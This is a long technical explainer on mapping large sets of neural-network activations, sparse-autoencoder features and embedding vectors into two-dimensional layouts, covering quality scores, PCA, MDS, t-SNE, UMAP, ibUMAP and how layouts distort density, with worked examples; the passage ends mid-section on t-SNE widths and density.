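# Mapping large sets of neural-network representations for people to read

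## What is mapped, and what a map is for

A map of neural-network representations is a two-dimensional picture of a large set of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into vectors, and researchers call a vector a representation when it encodes all or part of an input. Each vector becomes a dot on the map, and dots that lie close together should stand for similar vectors. Researchers draw these maps because the sets have grown far too large to read. A vector may have hundreds or thousands of entries but a dot has only two coordinates, so every map loses information, and the map itself doesn't show what was lost.

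### Activations, embedding vectors and features

The vector (3, 0, 2) is a point in a space of three dimensions, and a vector with 768 entries is a point in a space of 768. A network computes its vectors in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, has 26 layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If "I like cats" is three tokens, each layer outputs three vectors, one per token, and the 26 layers output 78 in total. Each of these vectors is an activation, a representation read from a given layer while the network processes an input. The vectors for "cats" at layers 12 and 20 are two different activations.

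Some networks output a single vector, called an embedding vector, for a whole text or image. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for drawing such data, uses 485,859 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia as one of its test cases. A language model turned each paragraph into 768 numbers, so each paragraph is one point.

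Features take more explaining. Researchers once hoped that each entry of an activation, each neuron, would stand for one thing. In practice, as Google DeepMind (2024) explains, a neuron is active for many unrelated things, and an activation is a mixture of a few ingredients out of possibly millions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover the ingredients. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two formulas. For an activation x with n entries,

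$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder on the left produces M weights, with M much larger than n, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder on the right multiplies each weight by one column of the matrix W_dec and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum x̂ towards the original x and at the same time penalises the number of weights that are not zero:

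$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The columns of W_dec form a dictionary of directions, and each direction is a feature. With a dictionary of 16,384, the activation for "cats" might come out as 4 times a direction for cats plus 1.5 times a direction for expressions of liking, with zero for the other 16,382. (The numbers are invented; the phrase "I like cats" is the example on the page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* tools.)

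Features come without names. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) collected the 16 passages on which each of 36,864 features from a small model called SmolLM2 was most active, and had a language model write a short description of each feature. Feature 12378 was active at the ends of sentences, and feature 3522 on the names of keyboard keys. Such a description is a guess about the direction, which is why Lieberum and colleagues call the directions "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself may use. Most other papers use "feature" for both.

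### Too many to read

Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 sparse autoencoders with more than 30 million features in total, though they expect many to overlap. Reading each feature for ten seconds would take one person about 83,000 hours, or roughly forty working years. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for every layer of five newer models, and the largest dictionaries hold about a million features each. Activations are even more numerous than features. Storing those from eight billion tokens, at one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, takes about 100 tebibytes of disk.

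A patient person could look through a set of 36,864 features in two or three weeks. They would then have an impression of each feature but little idea of how the features relate to one another, because there are about 680 million pairs to compare.

Researchers mostly avoid the problem by ranking features by how often or how strongly they activate, or by searching for ones similar to a feature they already know. Marcílio-Jr and Eler object that these methods are local and query-driven. The methods work well for someone with a hypothesis, who can search for "deception" and may find features about it, but they will not reveal a family of features that nobody thought to look for.

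A survey of the whole set helps answer other questions, such as what the set contains and what is common in it. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, plotted 16,384 Gemma features and saw that many concerned programming, which they attributed to the training data. The number of features on a subject is different from how often the subject comes up, however, since one feature may be active on every comma in a corpus while a hundred others divide up a rare corner of programming. A survey can also help with finding things nobody was looking for. De Bodt and colleagues report that maps of their own data exposed clusters of retracted papers among scientific abstracts, and that other maps revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, makes a similar case for using features to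 find things nobody had specified beforehand. Finally, a survey can show where to look next, which may be most of its value for a set of a million items.

### Two meanings of "embedding"

In the literature, "embedding" can mean either the long vector that a model outputs for a text or the two-dimensional positions that an algorithm computes from such vectors. De Bodt and colleagues use it mainly for the positions and note that people often use it for the vectors too. This report uses "embedding vector" only for what the model outputs, "layout" for the computed positions, and "map" for a layout as drawn for a reader, with its colours, contours and labels. The exception is the term "neighbour embedding", the established name for a family of layout methods that pull neighbours together and push other points apart. The best-known of these methods are t-SNE and UMAP.

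### Distance, neighbours, density

To say that two vectors are alike, one needs a distance. Euclidean distance is the straight line between two points, the square root of the summed squared differences of their entries. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and it ignores their length. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, while their Euclidean distance is √5, about 2.24. For vectors of length 1 the two measures always agree on which of two points is nearer, because

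$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

De Bodt and colleagues rescaled their Wikipedia vectors to length 1 for this reason. Lieberum and colleagues also hold the directions in their dictionaries to length 1. The choice therefore hardly matters for those features, but it matters a good deal for raw activations, whose lengths they found can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

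The k nearest neighbours of a vector are the k other vectors closest to it. Linking every vector to its k nearest neighbours gives the neighbour graph, and most layout methods in use today rely only on this graph for information about the data. The Wikipedia paragraphs form about 118 billion pairs, but with k = 15 the graph keeps only some 7 million links. A vector can also be missing from the nearest neighbours of its own nearest neighbour, just as the city nearest to a remote village has other places closer to it than the village.

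Density is the number of vectors per unit of volume around a point. A simple estimate takes the distance r to the k-th neighbour and divides k by the volume of a ball of that radius. The volume grows as r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 although it sits in three-dimensional space. Many collections of vectors appear to have an intrinsic dimension far below their number of coordinates. If one vector's k-th neighbour is half as far away as another's, the density around it is 4 times as high when d is 2 and 1,024 times as high when d is 10.

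### Three scores on five points

Scores can measure how much of this a layout keeps, and five points are enough to work them out by hand. The points below lie in a plane, and the layout puts them on a line by dropping their height. This causes the same kind of loss as going from 768 dimensions to two.

| Point | Position in the data | Position in the layout | Nearest in the data | Nearest in the layout |
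|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | B | B |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | A | A |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | B | E |
| D | (8, 6) | 8 | E | E |
| E | (4, 9) | 4 | D | C |

In the data, A, B and C form a group along the ground, and D and E are well above it, 5 apart. But in the layout, E is right beside C.

Neighbour recall is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the data that are still among its k nearest in the layout, averaged over all points. With k = 1, the points A, B and D keep their neighbour and C and E lose theirs, so recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Real maps often score much lower. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, with k = 10, de Bodt and colleagues measured 0.26 for t-SNE and 0.08 for UMAP. Both are far above the roughly 0.00002 expected from a random layout. Still, on the UMAP layout, a paragraph's ten nearest dots include, on average, fewer than one of its ten nearest neighbours in the data.

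Recall treats a near miss like a gross error. If the eleventh-nearest paragraph takes the place of the tenth, a reader has lost nothing worth mentioning. Trustworthiness takes this into account by penalising each false neighbour according to how far down the list it stood in the data. As given in the documentation of scikit-learn's *trustworthiness*, a function in a widely used Python library, the formula for n points is

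$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \max(0,\; r(i,j)-k)$$

Here j runs over the k nearest neighbours of point i in the layout, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the data. With k = 1 again, C's neighbour in the layout is E, which is the farthest point from C in the data, so it has rank 4 and the penalty is 3. E's neighbour in the layout is C, which has rank 2 in the data, so the penalty is 1. The other three points incur no penalty. The fraction in front is 1/15, so T = 1 − 4/15, about 0.73. For a large set, a random layout scores about 0.5, so a trustworthiness of 0.5 does not mean that the map is half right. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) describes continuity as the counterpart of trustworthiness. Continuity penalises points that were neighbours in the data but are no longer neighbours in the layout.

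The silhouette score measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the rest of its own group and b its mean distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the point is closer on average to another group than to its own. With the groups {A, B, C} and {D, E}, point E scores 0.47 in the data and −0.33 in the layout, and the average over all five points falls from 0.65 to 0.32. A reported score needs to specify the space in which it was computed, because a good score in the layout does not show that the groups are well separated in the data.

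These scores can't be used to determine whether a map is good enough. De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best score any layout of a given dataset could reach is usually unknown, so the scores are more useful for comparing two layouts than for judging one on its own.

### From vectors to a map

Making a map takes seven steps. De Bodt and colleagues went through all of them to make their Wikipedia map, which shows how many decisions a single map requires.

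1. Choose the points. They took one vector per paragraph, computed with the article's title placed in front of the text, which presumably draws paragraphs of one article together. For features the choice is bigger. Marcílio-Jr and Eler mapped embedding vectors of the written descriptions, so nearness on their map means that two descriptions are alike, whatever the angle between the two directions inside the model.
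2. Choose a distance. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and used Euclidean distance.
3. Find the neighbours. For UMAP they kept the default of 15 per point.
4. Compute a layout. An algorithm starts from rough positions and shifts the dots over many rounds until the layout fits the neighbour graph reasonably well.
5. Group and label. They ran a clustering algorithm on the UMAP layout, then passed typical paragraphs and key phrases from each cluster to a language model, which wrote a name.
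6. Draw. Colour, dot size, transparency and even the order of plotting affect what a reader sees, and a large group can bury a small one.
7. Check the result against the original vectors, with scores like the three above and by looking up individual points.

A later step cannot recover information that an earlier one discarded. If the distance in step 2 measures similarity poorly, the layout may reproduce it faithfully and score well on trustworthiness, but still mislead readers.

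### Exploring and confirming

De Bodt and colleagues argue that a finished map should not be used to support a definitive claim. They draw on a distinction that goes back to the statistician John Tukey. Exploratory analysis looks for a hypothesis in the data, while confirmatory analysis tests one already stated. Tukey called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated", and de Bodt and colleagues treat two-dimensional layouts as exploratory tools. They compare a layout to a microscope when a researcher uses it to discover something, and to a geographical map when it helps readers find their way around a published dataset. They advise against running further computation on the two-dimensional positions and recommend testing independently whatever the picture suggests. By that standard, the clusters from step 5 are only annotation, and the review's caption warns against using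 them for anything else.

If a map of features shows an isolated group of forty dots, all with labels about dates, this suggests, but does not establish, that the model treats dates differently from other numbers. To confirm it, a researcher would check whether the forty original directions are closer to each other than to the rest, then write new sentences with dates and with other numbers and see which features become active. Measuring the gap around the group on the map would add no evidence, because that gap is what prompted the suspicion.

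Some critics would drop such pictures altogether, and have likened reading them to reading tea leaves. De Bodt and colleagues reply that clustering also needs subjective choices, and arguably distorts more because it forces every point into a cluster, yet attracts less criticism. They think pictures are criticised more because they convince so immediately. That seems right. This immediacy lets a reader notice a cluster of retracted papers in a few seconds, but it also makes an artefact of the layout hard to ignore once seen.

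## How vectors become a two-dimensional layout

The simplest way to get from 768 numbers to two is to turn the axes so that two of them carry as much as possible, and then drop the other 766. Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century, does this. It subtracts the mean vector x̄ from every vector, computes the covariance matrix of the D entries, and takes the eigenvectors u₁ and u₂ with the largest eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. The data vary most along these two perpendicular directions, and a vector's coordinates along them give its position in the layout:

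$$y = \big(u_1^\top (x-\bar x),\; u_2^\top (x-\bar x)\big), \qquad \text{share of variance kept} = \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat projection that keeps the most variance. On the Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs, de Bodt and colleagues found that this projection keeps only 6.6% of the variance, and the layout was a fuzzy cloud. If all 768 directions varied equally, any two would hold 0.26%, so the data vary more in some directions than in others, but the variance is still spread over far too many directions to show on a page. PCA does much better on some other data. For about 23,800 cells from mouse cortex, whose data de Bodt and colleagues had first reduced to 50 dimensions, two components held 49.1% of the variance and the picture separated the three main classes of cell.

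### Why distances cannot simply be copied

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) drops the requirement that the layout be a projection. It moves the dots around until distances in the layout match distances in the data as well as possible. With δᵢⱼ for the distance between vectors i and j, it minimises

$$\text{stress} = \sum_{i<j} \big(\delta_{ij} - \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\big)^2$$

On the Wikipedia set, this fails even more visibly than PCA, although it seems to be what a map should do. It fails because distances in high-dimensional space tend to be similar. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 768-dimensional space averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. About two thirds of all pairs of random vectors of length 1 are therefore between 1.39 and 1.44 apart. In a plane, the distance between two random vectors of length 1 can easily be anything from 0 to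 2.

Researchers call this distance concentration. A squared distance is the sum of one term per dimension, and a sum of many roughly independent terms varies little relative to its size. The effect is milder for real paragraphs, because their vectors don't point in random directions and their intrinsic dimension is well below 768. But according to de Bodt and colleagues, it is still strong enough that two dimensions can't meaningfully reproduce the distances in the Wikipedia set. At most three dots on a page can be equally far from one another, and here nearly half a million would have to be almost equally far apart.

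Another problem is that nearly all of the stress comes from pairs of unrelated paragraphs, because the neighbour graph with k = 15 contains only about 0.006% of all pairs. Readers don't care about the exact distances between these paragraphs.

Neighbour embeddings are designed only to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, however far apart they were originally. This works as long as related texts are at least slightly closer to each other than to unrelated ones.

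### t-SNE, step by step

Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Roweis introduced stochastic neighbour embedding in 2002, and Laurens van der Maaten and Hinton modified it into t-SNE in 2008. The algorithm begins by turning distances into affinities. Around each vector i it places a Gaussian bell curve of width σᵢ, and gives every other vector j a share according to the height of the curve at j:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\delta_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\delta_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

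The shares of each vector add up to 1. The user doesn't set the widths σᵢ but a single number, the perplexity, which works as an effective number of neighbours:

$$\text{perplexity}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If 30 neighbours had equal shares and all other vectors had none, the perplexity would be 30, which is a common default. For each vector, the algorithm searches for the width that gives the user's chosen perplexity.

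Suppose a vector has four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the target perplexity is 2. Setting σ = 1 gives a perplexity of 1.73, which is too low, and σ = 2 gives 3.34, which is too high. The midpoint, σ = 1.5, gives 2.68. The search keeps halving the interval until it reaches a σ of about 1.14, where the affinities are 0.73, 0.23, 0.03 and 0.002. Doubling all four distances would double σ and leave the affinities unchanged, which is why t-SNE layouts don't preserve differences in density.

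The affinity of i for j usually differs from that of j for i. An outlier has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may have hundreds of closer vectors and hardly any affinity for the outlier. t-SNE therefore averages the two and divides by the number of points n, so that all affinities together sum to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

In the layout, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve, the Student-t kernel:

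$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

The Student-t kernel has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. Similarity drops to a hundredth of its maximum when two dots are 2.1 apart under the Gaussian exp(−d²), but 9.9 apart under the Student-t kernel. A plane has far less room than the original space, and the heavy tail lets moderately similar points spread outwards instead of crowding into the middle.

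The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities, and its gradient tells each dot where to move:

$$L = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j) - 4\sum_j q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)$$

Each dot moves against the gradient, so the sum with p pulls it towards its neighbours and the sum with q pushes it away from all other dots. Placing two neighbours far apart raises the loss a lot because their p is large. Two unrelated paragraphs have p close to 0 and add almost nothing to the loss directly, wherever they lie. They stay apart because the q values must sum to 1, so any similarity given to unrelated pairs leaves less for neighbours.

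At the start, a dot and its neighbours may be on opposite sides of the layout, with thousands of other dots between them. Implementations therefore multiply every pᵢⱼ by a constant, typically 12, for about the first 250 rounds. This step, called early exaggeration, makes attraction outweigh repulsion, so the dots contract into a small area where neighbours can move together. Then the factor returns to 1 and the layout spreads out.

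### UMAP, and the loss it does not minimise

UMAP, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville published in 2018, starts from the neighbour graph and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It first subtracts the distance ρᵢ to the nearest neighbour, and then divides by a local scale σᵢ:

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\Big), \qquad \text{with } \sigma_i \text{ such that } \sum_j v_{j|i} = \log_2 k$$

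For the vector with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, k is 4, so the weights must add up to 2. With ρ equal to 1, they do when σ is about 1.64.

| Distance | t-SNE affinity (perplexity 2) | UMAP weight (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Because of the offset, the nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. UMAP treats the weights as the probabilities that links exist, hence the name "fuzzy graph", and joins the two directions of a link by the probability that at least one of them exists:

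$$v_{ij} = v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}$$

If the link of weight 0.54 has weight 0.30 in the other direction, the result is 0.68.

The similarity of two dots in the layout is again a heavy-tailed curve, now with two constants, and the published loss is a cross-entropy over all pairs:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{i\neq j}\big[v_{ij}\log q_{ij} + (1-v_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\big]$$

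The user sets a minimum distance (0.1 by default), and the program fits a and b to it. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) gives the default values as a = 1.58 and b = 0.89.

The program never adds up this loss. It goes through the links in rounds and applies each link about as often as its weight suggests, so a link of weight 0.1 comes up once in ten rounds. When a link comes up, its two dots move towards each other. The program then draws about five random dots and pushes one end of the link away from each. This is negative sampling. With s for the squared distance between two dots, λ for the step size and ε for a small constant that prevents division by zero, the moves are

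$$\text{attraction: } -\lambda\,\frac{2ab\,s^{b-1}}{1+a s^b}\,(y_i-y_j), \qquad \text{repulsion: } \lambda\,\frac{2b}{(\varepsilon+s)(1+a s^b)}\,(y_i-y_j)$$

Islam and Fleischer found that at UMAP's initial step size of 1, attraction makes two dots less than 1.07 apart overshoot each other and end up further apart. By their formula, a pair 0.5 apart ends up about 1.7 apart. At a step size of 0.1, the same pair moves closer, to 0.28. This is why UMAP has to shrink its steps to zero over the run. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, neighbours ended up 0.56 apart on average with shrinking steps. Without shrinking, they ended up 1.71 apart on average and the clusters looked blurred.

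The sampling also changes what the program minimises, as Sebastian Damrich and Fred Hamprecht showed in 2021. In the published loss, repulsion between i and k has weight 1 − vᵢₖ, which is 1 for almost every pair, so each Wikipedia paragraph should receive a full push from nearly half a million others. In the program, it receives about five pushes each time one of its links is sampled. The expected counts in *ibUMAP*, by Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), give repulsion an effective weight, relative to attraction, of about mdᵢ/2n instead of 1, where m is the number of random draws (5) and dᵢ is the total weight of the links at i. With dᵢ around 5, repulsion on the Wikipedia set is tens of thousands of times weaker than in the published loss.

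Using the full repulsion would not improve the maps. *ActUp* (Draganov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which UMAP diverged when every point repelled every other. The familiar look of UMAP maps thus depends on a shortcut that UMAP's developers introduced for speed, and the cross-entropy is a poor guide to what the maps show.

### A spectrum from attraction to repulsion

t-SNE and UMAP come from different theories, but the balance of attraction and repulsion gives a way to compare them. Jan Niklas Böhm, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak proposed in 2022 that many methods lie on a single spectrum. Laplacian eigenmaps, which take their coordinates from eigenvectors of the neighbour graph, are at the end where attraction is strongest. ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks, comes next, followed by UMAP and then t-SNE. Strong attraction brings out continuous shapes, while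 strong repulsion breaks the layout into many small clusters.

The details of the weights matter much less than this balance. Draganov and colleagues implemented t-SNE and UMAP in one program and switched each difference between them on and off in turn, including the nearest-neighbour offset, the way the two directions are joined, and the constants a and b. The only difference that turned one method's output into the other's was that t-SNE divides its similarities by their sum, while UMAP does not.

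De Bodt and colleagues say that UMAP attracts more strongly than t-SNE on the attraction-repulsion spectrum, but a theorem in *ActUp* gives UMAP the lower ratio of attraction to repulsion. The theorem applies to pairs that are far apart in the data and treats the gaps between dots as independent random draws. Attraction acts almost entirely on close pairs, so the spectrum seems to be the better guide to a finished map. Both accounts agree that UMAP makes visibly tighter clusters with more empty space between them.

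Islam and Fleischer changed one force at a time on the MNIST digits. Lowering b to 0.4 in the repulsion alone kept the same clusters but made them more compact. Lowering it in the attraction alone produced new structure inside the clusters. The 4s separated from the 9s, and 4s with a closed top lay between the two. They warn that some extra clusters of this kind may be fragments of a group that belongs together.

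Newer methods mostly change the same two forces. PaCMAP (2021) also attracts pairs that are moderately far apart in the data, mainly in the early rounds, to settle the overall arrangement before the details. Its attraction is too weak to overshoot, and Islam and Fleischer found that PaCMAP gave nearly the same neighbour distances with or without shrinking the step size. Its successor, LocalMAP, is claimed to separate all ten MNIST digits. Islam and Fleischer got the same separation from ordinary UMAP by changing the forces, which suggests that the methods differ less than their names imply.

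### Starting positions and settings

Both losses have many local minima, so the final layout depends on where the dots start. Islam and Fleischer ran UMAP on MNIST 100 times from random positions and compared the layouts after shifting, rotating, reflecting and scaling them to fit. The remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes distance, is 0 for identical layouts. It averaged 0.78 for random starts and 0.13 for starts from PCA. The effect was smaller on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, where the averages were 0.24 and 0.05.

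A layout can split a natural group into two clusters because attraction fades with distance. If the group's two halves start on opposite sides of the layout, the pull between them may be too weak to bring them together. When Islam and Fleischer added a pull that grows with distance, the mismatch on MNIST fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Current programs avoid most of this problem by starting from PCA, as the t-SNE library used by de Bodt and colleagues does, or from Laplacian eigenmaps, as UMAP does. The large-scale arrangement of a map may therefore depend as much on the starting positions as on the pulling and pushing that follow.

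The most important setting is the number of neighbours, or perplexity in t-SNE. A small value emphasises fine groups, while a large one brings in relations over a wider range. UMAP's minimum distance controls how tightly dots may pack, but Islam and Fleischer saw little change in how compact the clusters were when they lowered it from 0.1 to 0.0001 on MNIST. De Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several values of settings that have a meaning, such as the number of neighbours, and leaving the optimiser's technical settings alone. They made an exception for the Wikipedia set, raising the number of UMAP rounds to 500 to make sure the layout had settled.

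### Six layouts of Wikipedia

De Bodt and colleagues mapped the Wikipedia paragraphs with six methods, mostly at default settings. PHATE, the only one not yet described, simulates random walks on the neighbour graph and applies MDS to distances derived from them. The table gives neighbour recall for k = 10 and the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the layout. They estimated the correlation from 1,000 random paragraphs, each paired with all the others.

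| Method | Distance correlation | Neighbour recall | What the layout looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.32 | 0.00 | Fuzzy cloud |
| MDS | 0.63 | 0.00 | Fuzzy, with even less structure |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.18 | 0.01 | Hard to interpret |
| PHATE | 0.14 | 0.02 | Hard to interpret |
| t-SNE | 0.27 | 0.26 | Many small clusters, such as single countries |
| UMAP | 0.23 | 0.08 | Larger clusters, clearly separated |

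MDS has by far the best distance correlation, but the fraction of nearest neighbours it keeps rounds to 0.00. A reader who clicked on a paragraph about volcanoes would find nothing related next to it. PCA also loses the neighbours, and on this set its distance correlation is barely above that of t-SNE. On the mouse cells, PCA made up for the lost neighbours with a much higher distance correlation, 0.92 compared with 0.45 for t-SNE.

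The choice between t-SNE and UMAP depends on how the map will be used, despite the threefold difference in recall. t-SNE is better for looking up related paragraphs, while UMAP's broad, separate regions make an easier overview. The published pictures slightly favour UMAP because all six are coloured by clusters that the reviewers computed from the UMAP layout.

The ranking also depends on the shape of the data. Another test set contained cells sampled from lab-grown brain tissue as it developed. Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE showed the development as a continuous path, but UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasized separate clusters and hid the path. Wikipedia topics evidently form clumps, but some collections of activations or features may not. De Bodt and colleagues advise drawing the same data with several methods for this reason.

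### Handling millions of points

A direct computation compares every pair of points once to find neighbours in the data, and again in every round to compute repulsion. For ten million points, each pass takes about 50 trillion comparisons.

Programs avoid comparing every pair of vectors by accepting approximate neighbours. A common method, nearest-neighbour descent, starts with random guesses and repeatedly compares each vector with the neighbours of its current neighbours, because two vectors close to a third are often close to each other. It misses some true neighbours but needs only a small fraction of the comparisons. Calculating attraction then takes little computation, since it acts only along the links of the graph.

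Every dot repels every other, so the work of computing all the repulsion in each round grows as n² for n dots. Three shortcuts are widely used. Barnes-Hut t-SNE sorts the dots into a tree of nested squares and treats the dots in a distant square as a single heavy dot, so the work grows as n log n. FFT-based t-SNE spreads the dots over a regular grid, computes the repulsion between grid cells with a fast Fourier transform, and uses the result to estimate the repulsion on each dot. UMAP's negative sampling computes repulsion for only a small random sample of pairs. On the Wikipedia set, it samples about ten to twenty million pairs per round if the links at each paragraph have a total weight of 4 to 8.

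Like UMAP, t-SNE can sample repulsions. In a second theorem, Draganov and colleagues show that when the similarities are normalised, as in t-SNE, the ratio of attraction to repulsion does not depend on the number of repulsions sampled. Their program produces t-SNE layouts by sampling one random repulsion per point, and it runs faster than the standard UMAP program.

With these methods, current t-SNE programs can handle tens of millions of points, according to de Bodt and colleagues. Graphics processors (GPUs) make the programs faster still, but de Bodt and colleagues say that efficient GPU programs and ways to split one layout among several GPUs still need work. Splitting a layout matters especially for activations, because a few billion of them do not fit in the memory of any single GPU.

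### ibUMAP

Chen, Xue and colleagues combined UMAP's graph with the FFT approach in a program called ibUMAP. It builds the graph and starting positions as UMAP does and replaces only the stage that moves the dots. UMAP moves dots one link at a time, so each move depends on earlier moves and on the random draws. ibUMAP computes all forces from the dots' current positions, then moves all the dots at once.

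To compute repulsion from every dot without visiting every pair, Chen and colleagues split the sum. If Kᵢⱼ is the strength of repulsion at the distance between dots i and j, then

$$\sum_j K_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j) = y_i\sum_j K_{ij} \;-\; \sum_j K_{ij}\,y_j$$

In two dimensions, the right-hand side needs only three sums at each position: the sum of K, the sum of K times the horizontal coordinate x, and the sum of K times the vertical coordinate y. The program adds 1, x and y for each dot to the dot's grid cell, combines the cells with a Fourier transform, and reads off the three sums for each dot. It then scales each dot's result by the total weight of the dot's links to imitate the average effect of UMAP's sampling.

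Moving all the dots at once is risky because a dot with many links accumulates large forces. Chen and colleagues therefore cap K, limit the length of each repulsive step and weaken attraction at the most connected dots. Without the limit on repulsion, 555 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images moved so far out that the main body of the layout shrank into a corner.

They tested these changes one at a time on 59 datasets, using the same graph and starting positions throughout. Ordinary UMAP kept 42.8% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours on average, and the finished ibUMAP kept 40.7%. The Fourier approximation caused almost none of the loss. Moving all dots at once lowered the average by three percentage points, and capping K lowered it by two and a half. Later changes to how attraction acts recovered most of this loss.

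The main comparison covered 71 datasets, ranging from 150 points to 4,167,869, where each point in the largest was a mouse brain cell. On a CPU, ibUMAP was typically 3.3 times as fast as umap-learn, the standard UMAP program, though it was slower on all six datasets with fewer than 1,000 points. On a GPU, ibUMAP was slightly slower at the median than cuML, a GPU version of UMAP, but it was faster on all 11 datasets with more than 100,000 points and 1.44 times as fast on the six with a million or more.

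Speeding up the layout stage saves little time when building the graph takes much longer. On GPU runs with 100,000 points or more, building the graph took about 80% of ibUMAP's time and the layout stage took about 8%. For three million word vectors from Google News, building the graph took 27 seconds and the layout took three. When Chen and colleagues fixed the random seed to make runs repeatable, building the graph took 27 minutes because the program had to search for neighbours exhaustively.

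ibUMAP is faster than umap-learn but preserves less of the original structure. On the 66 datasets that every program could process, the median share of neighbours preserved in CPU runs was 0.37 for umap-learn and 0.34 for ibUMAP, and the median rank correlation of distances was 0.61 and 0.55, respectively. It is uncertain whether these results apply to language-model vectors, because at least 50 of the 71 datasets are measurements of cells, most of them already reduced to 50 dimensions or fewer, and the Google News vectors are the only large set derived from language.

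In exchange, ibUMAP's layouts vary less from run to run. Without a fixed seed, two runs of umap-learn on the same data shared a median of only 69% of each dot's 15 nearest neighbours in the layout, compared with 84% for two runs of ibUMAP. Some of the fine detail in an ordinary UMAP map is therefore due to chance. A fixed seed makes the runs identical, but it limits umap-learn to one processor core. On a set of 56,962 cells, this raised the time from 15 to 49 seconds, while ibUMAP took 7 seconds with or without a seed.

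ibUMAP's more stable layouts did not make clusters more dependable. Chen and colleagues laid out those cells repeatedly without a fixed random seed and ran a clustering algorithm on each layout. Distances in one ibUMAP layout had a rank correlation of 0.999 with those in another, yet 22% of the cells changed cluster between runs, about as many as with ordinary UMAP.

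## Why density on the map differs from density in the data

A layout can misrepresent density even if it comes out the same in every run. t-SNE, UMAP and ibUMAP all remove differences in density before they place any dots, and reducing many dimensions to two distorts density further.

### How the widths absorb density

t-SNE fits the width σᵢ of each vector's Gaussian curve to the chosen perplexity. In their original paper, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, argued that no single width is likely to suit a whole dataset, because density varies and dense regions need narrower curves.

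The affinities depend on distances only through the ratio δᵢⱼ/σᵢ. If all the distances around a vector become α times as long, a width α times as large restores every ratio:

$$\frac{(\alpha\,\delta_{ij})^2}{2(\alpha\,\sigma_i)^2} = \frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

If a point's distances to all the others and its width σᵢ are both multiplied by α, its affinities stay the same, and so does its perplexity. Since perplexity rises with σ, no other width gives the chosen value, so the search has to end at ασᵢ. Apart from the starting positions, the layout stage receives only the affinities. *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization* (Narayan, Berger and Cho, 2021) concludes that the original differences in density are entirely lost at this point.

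The widths themselves are a good record of density. Murray and Pickarski (2024), in *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE*, proved what they converge to as the dataset grows. With d as the intrinsic dimension, their result amounts to

$$\sigma(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi e}}\left(\frac{\text{perplexity}}{\text{density at }x}\right)^{1/d}$$

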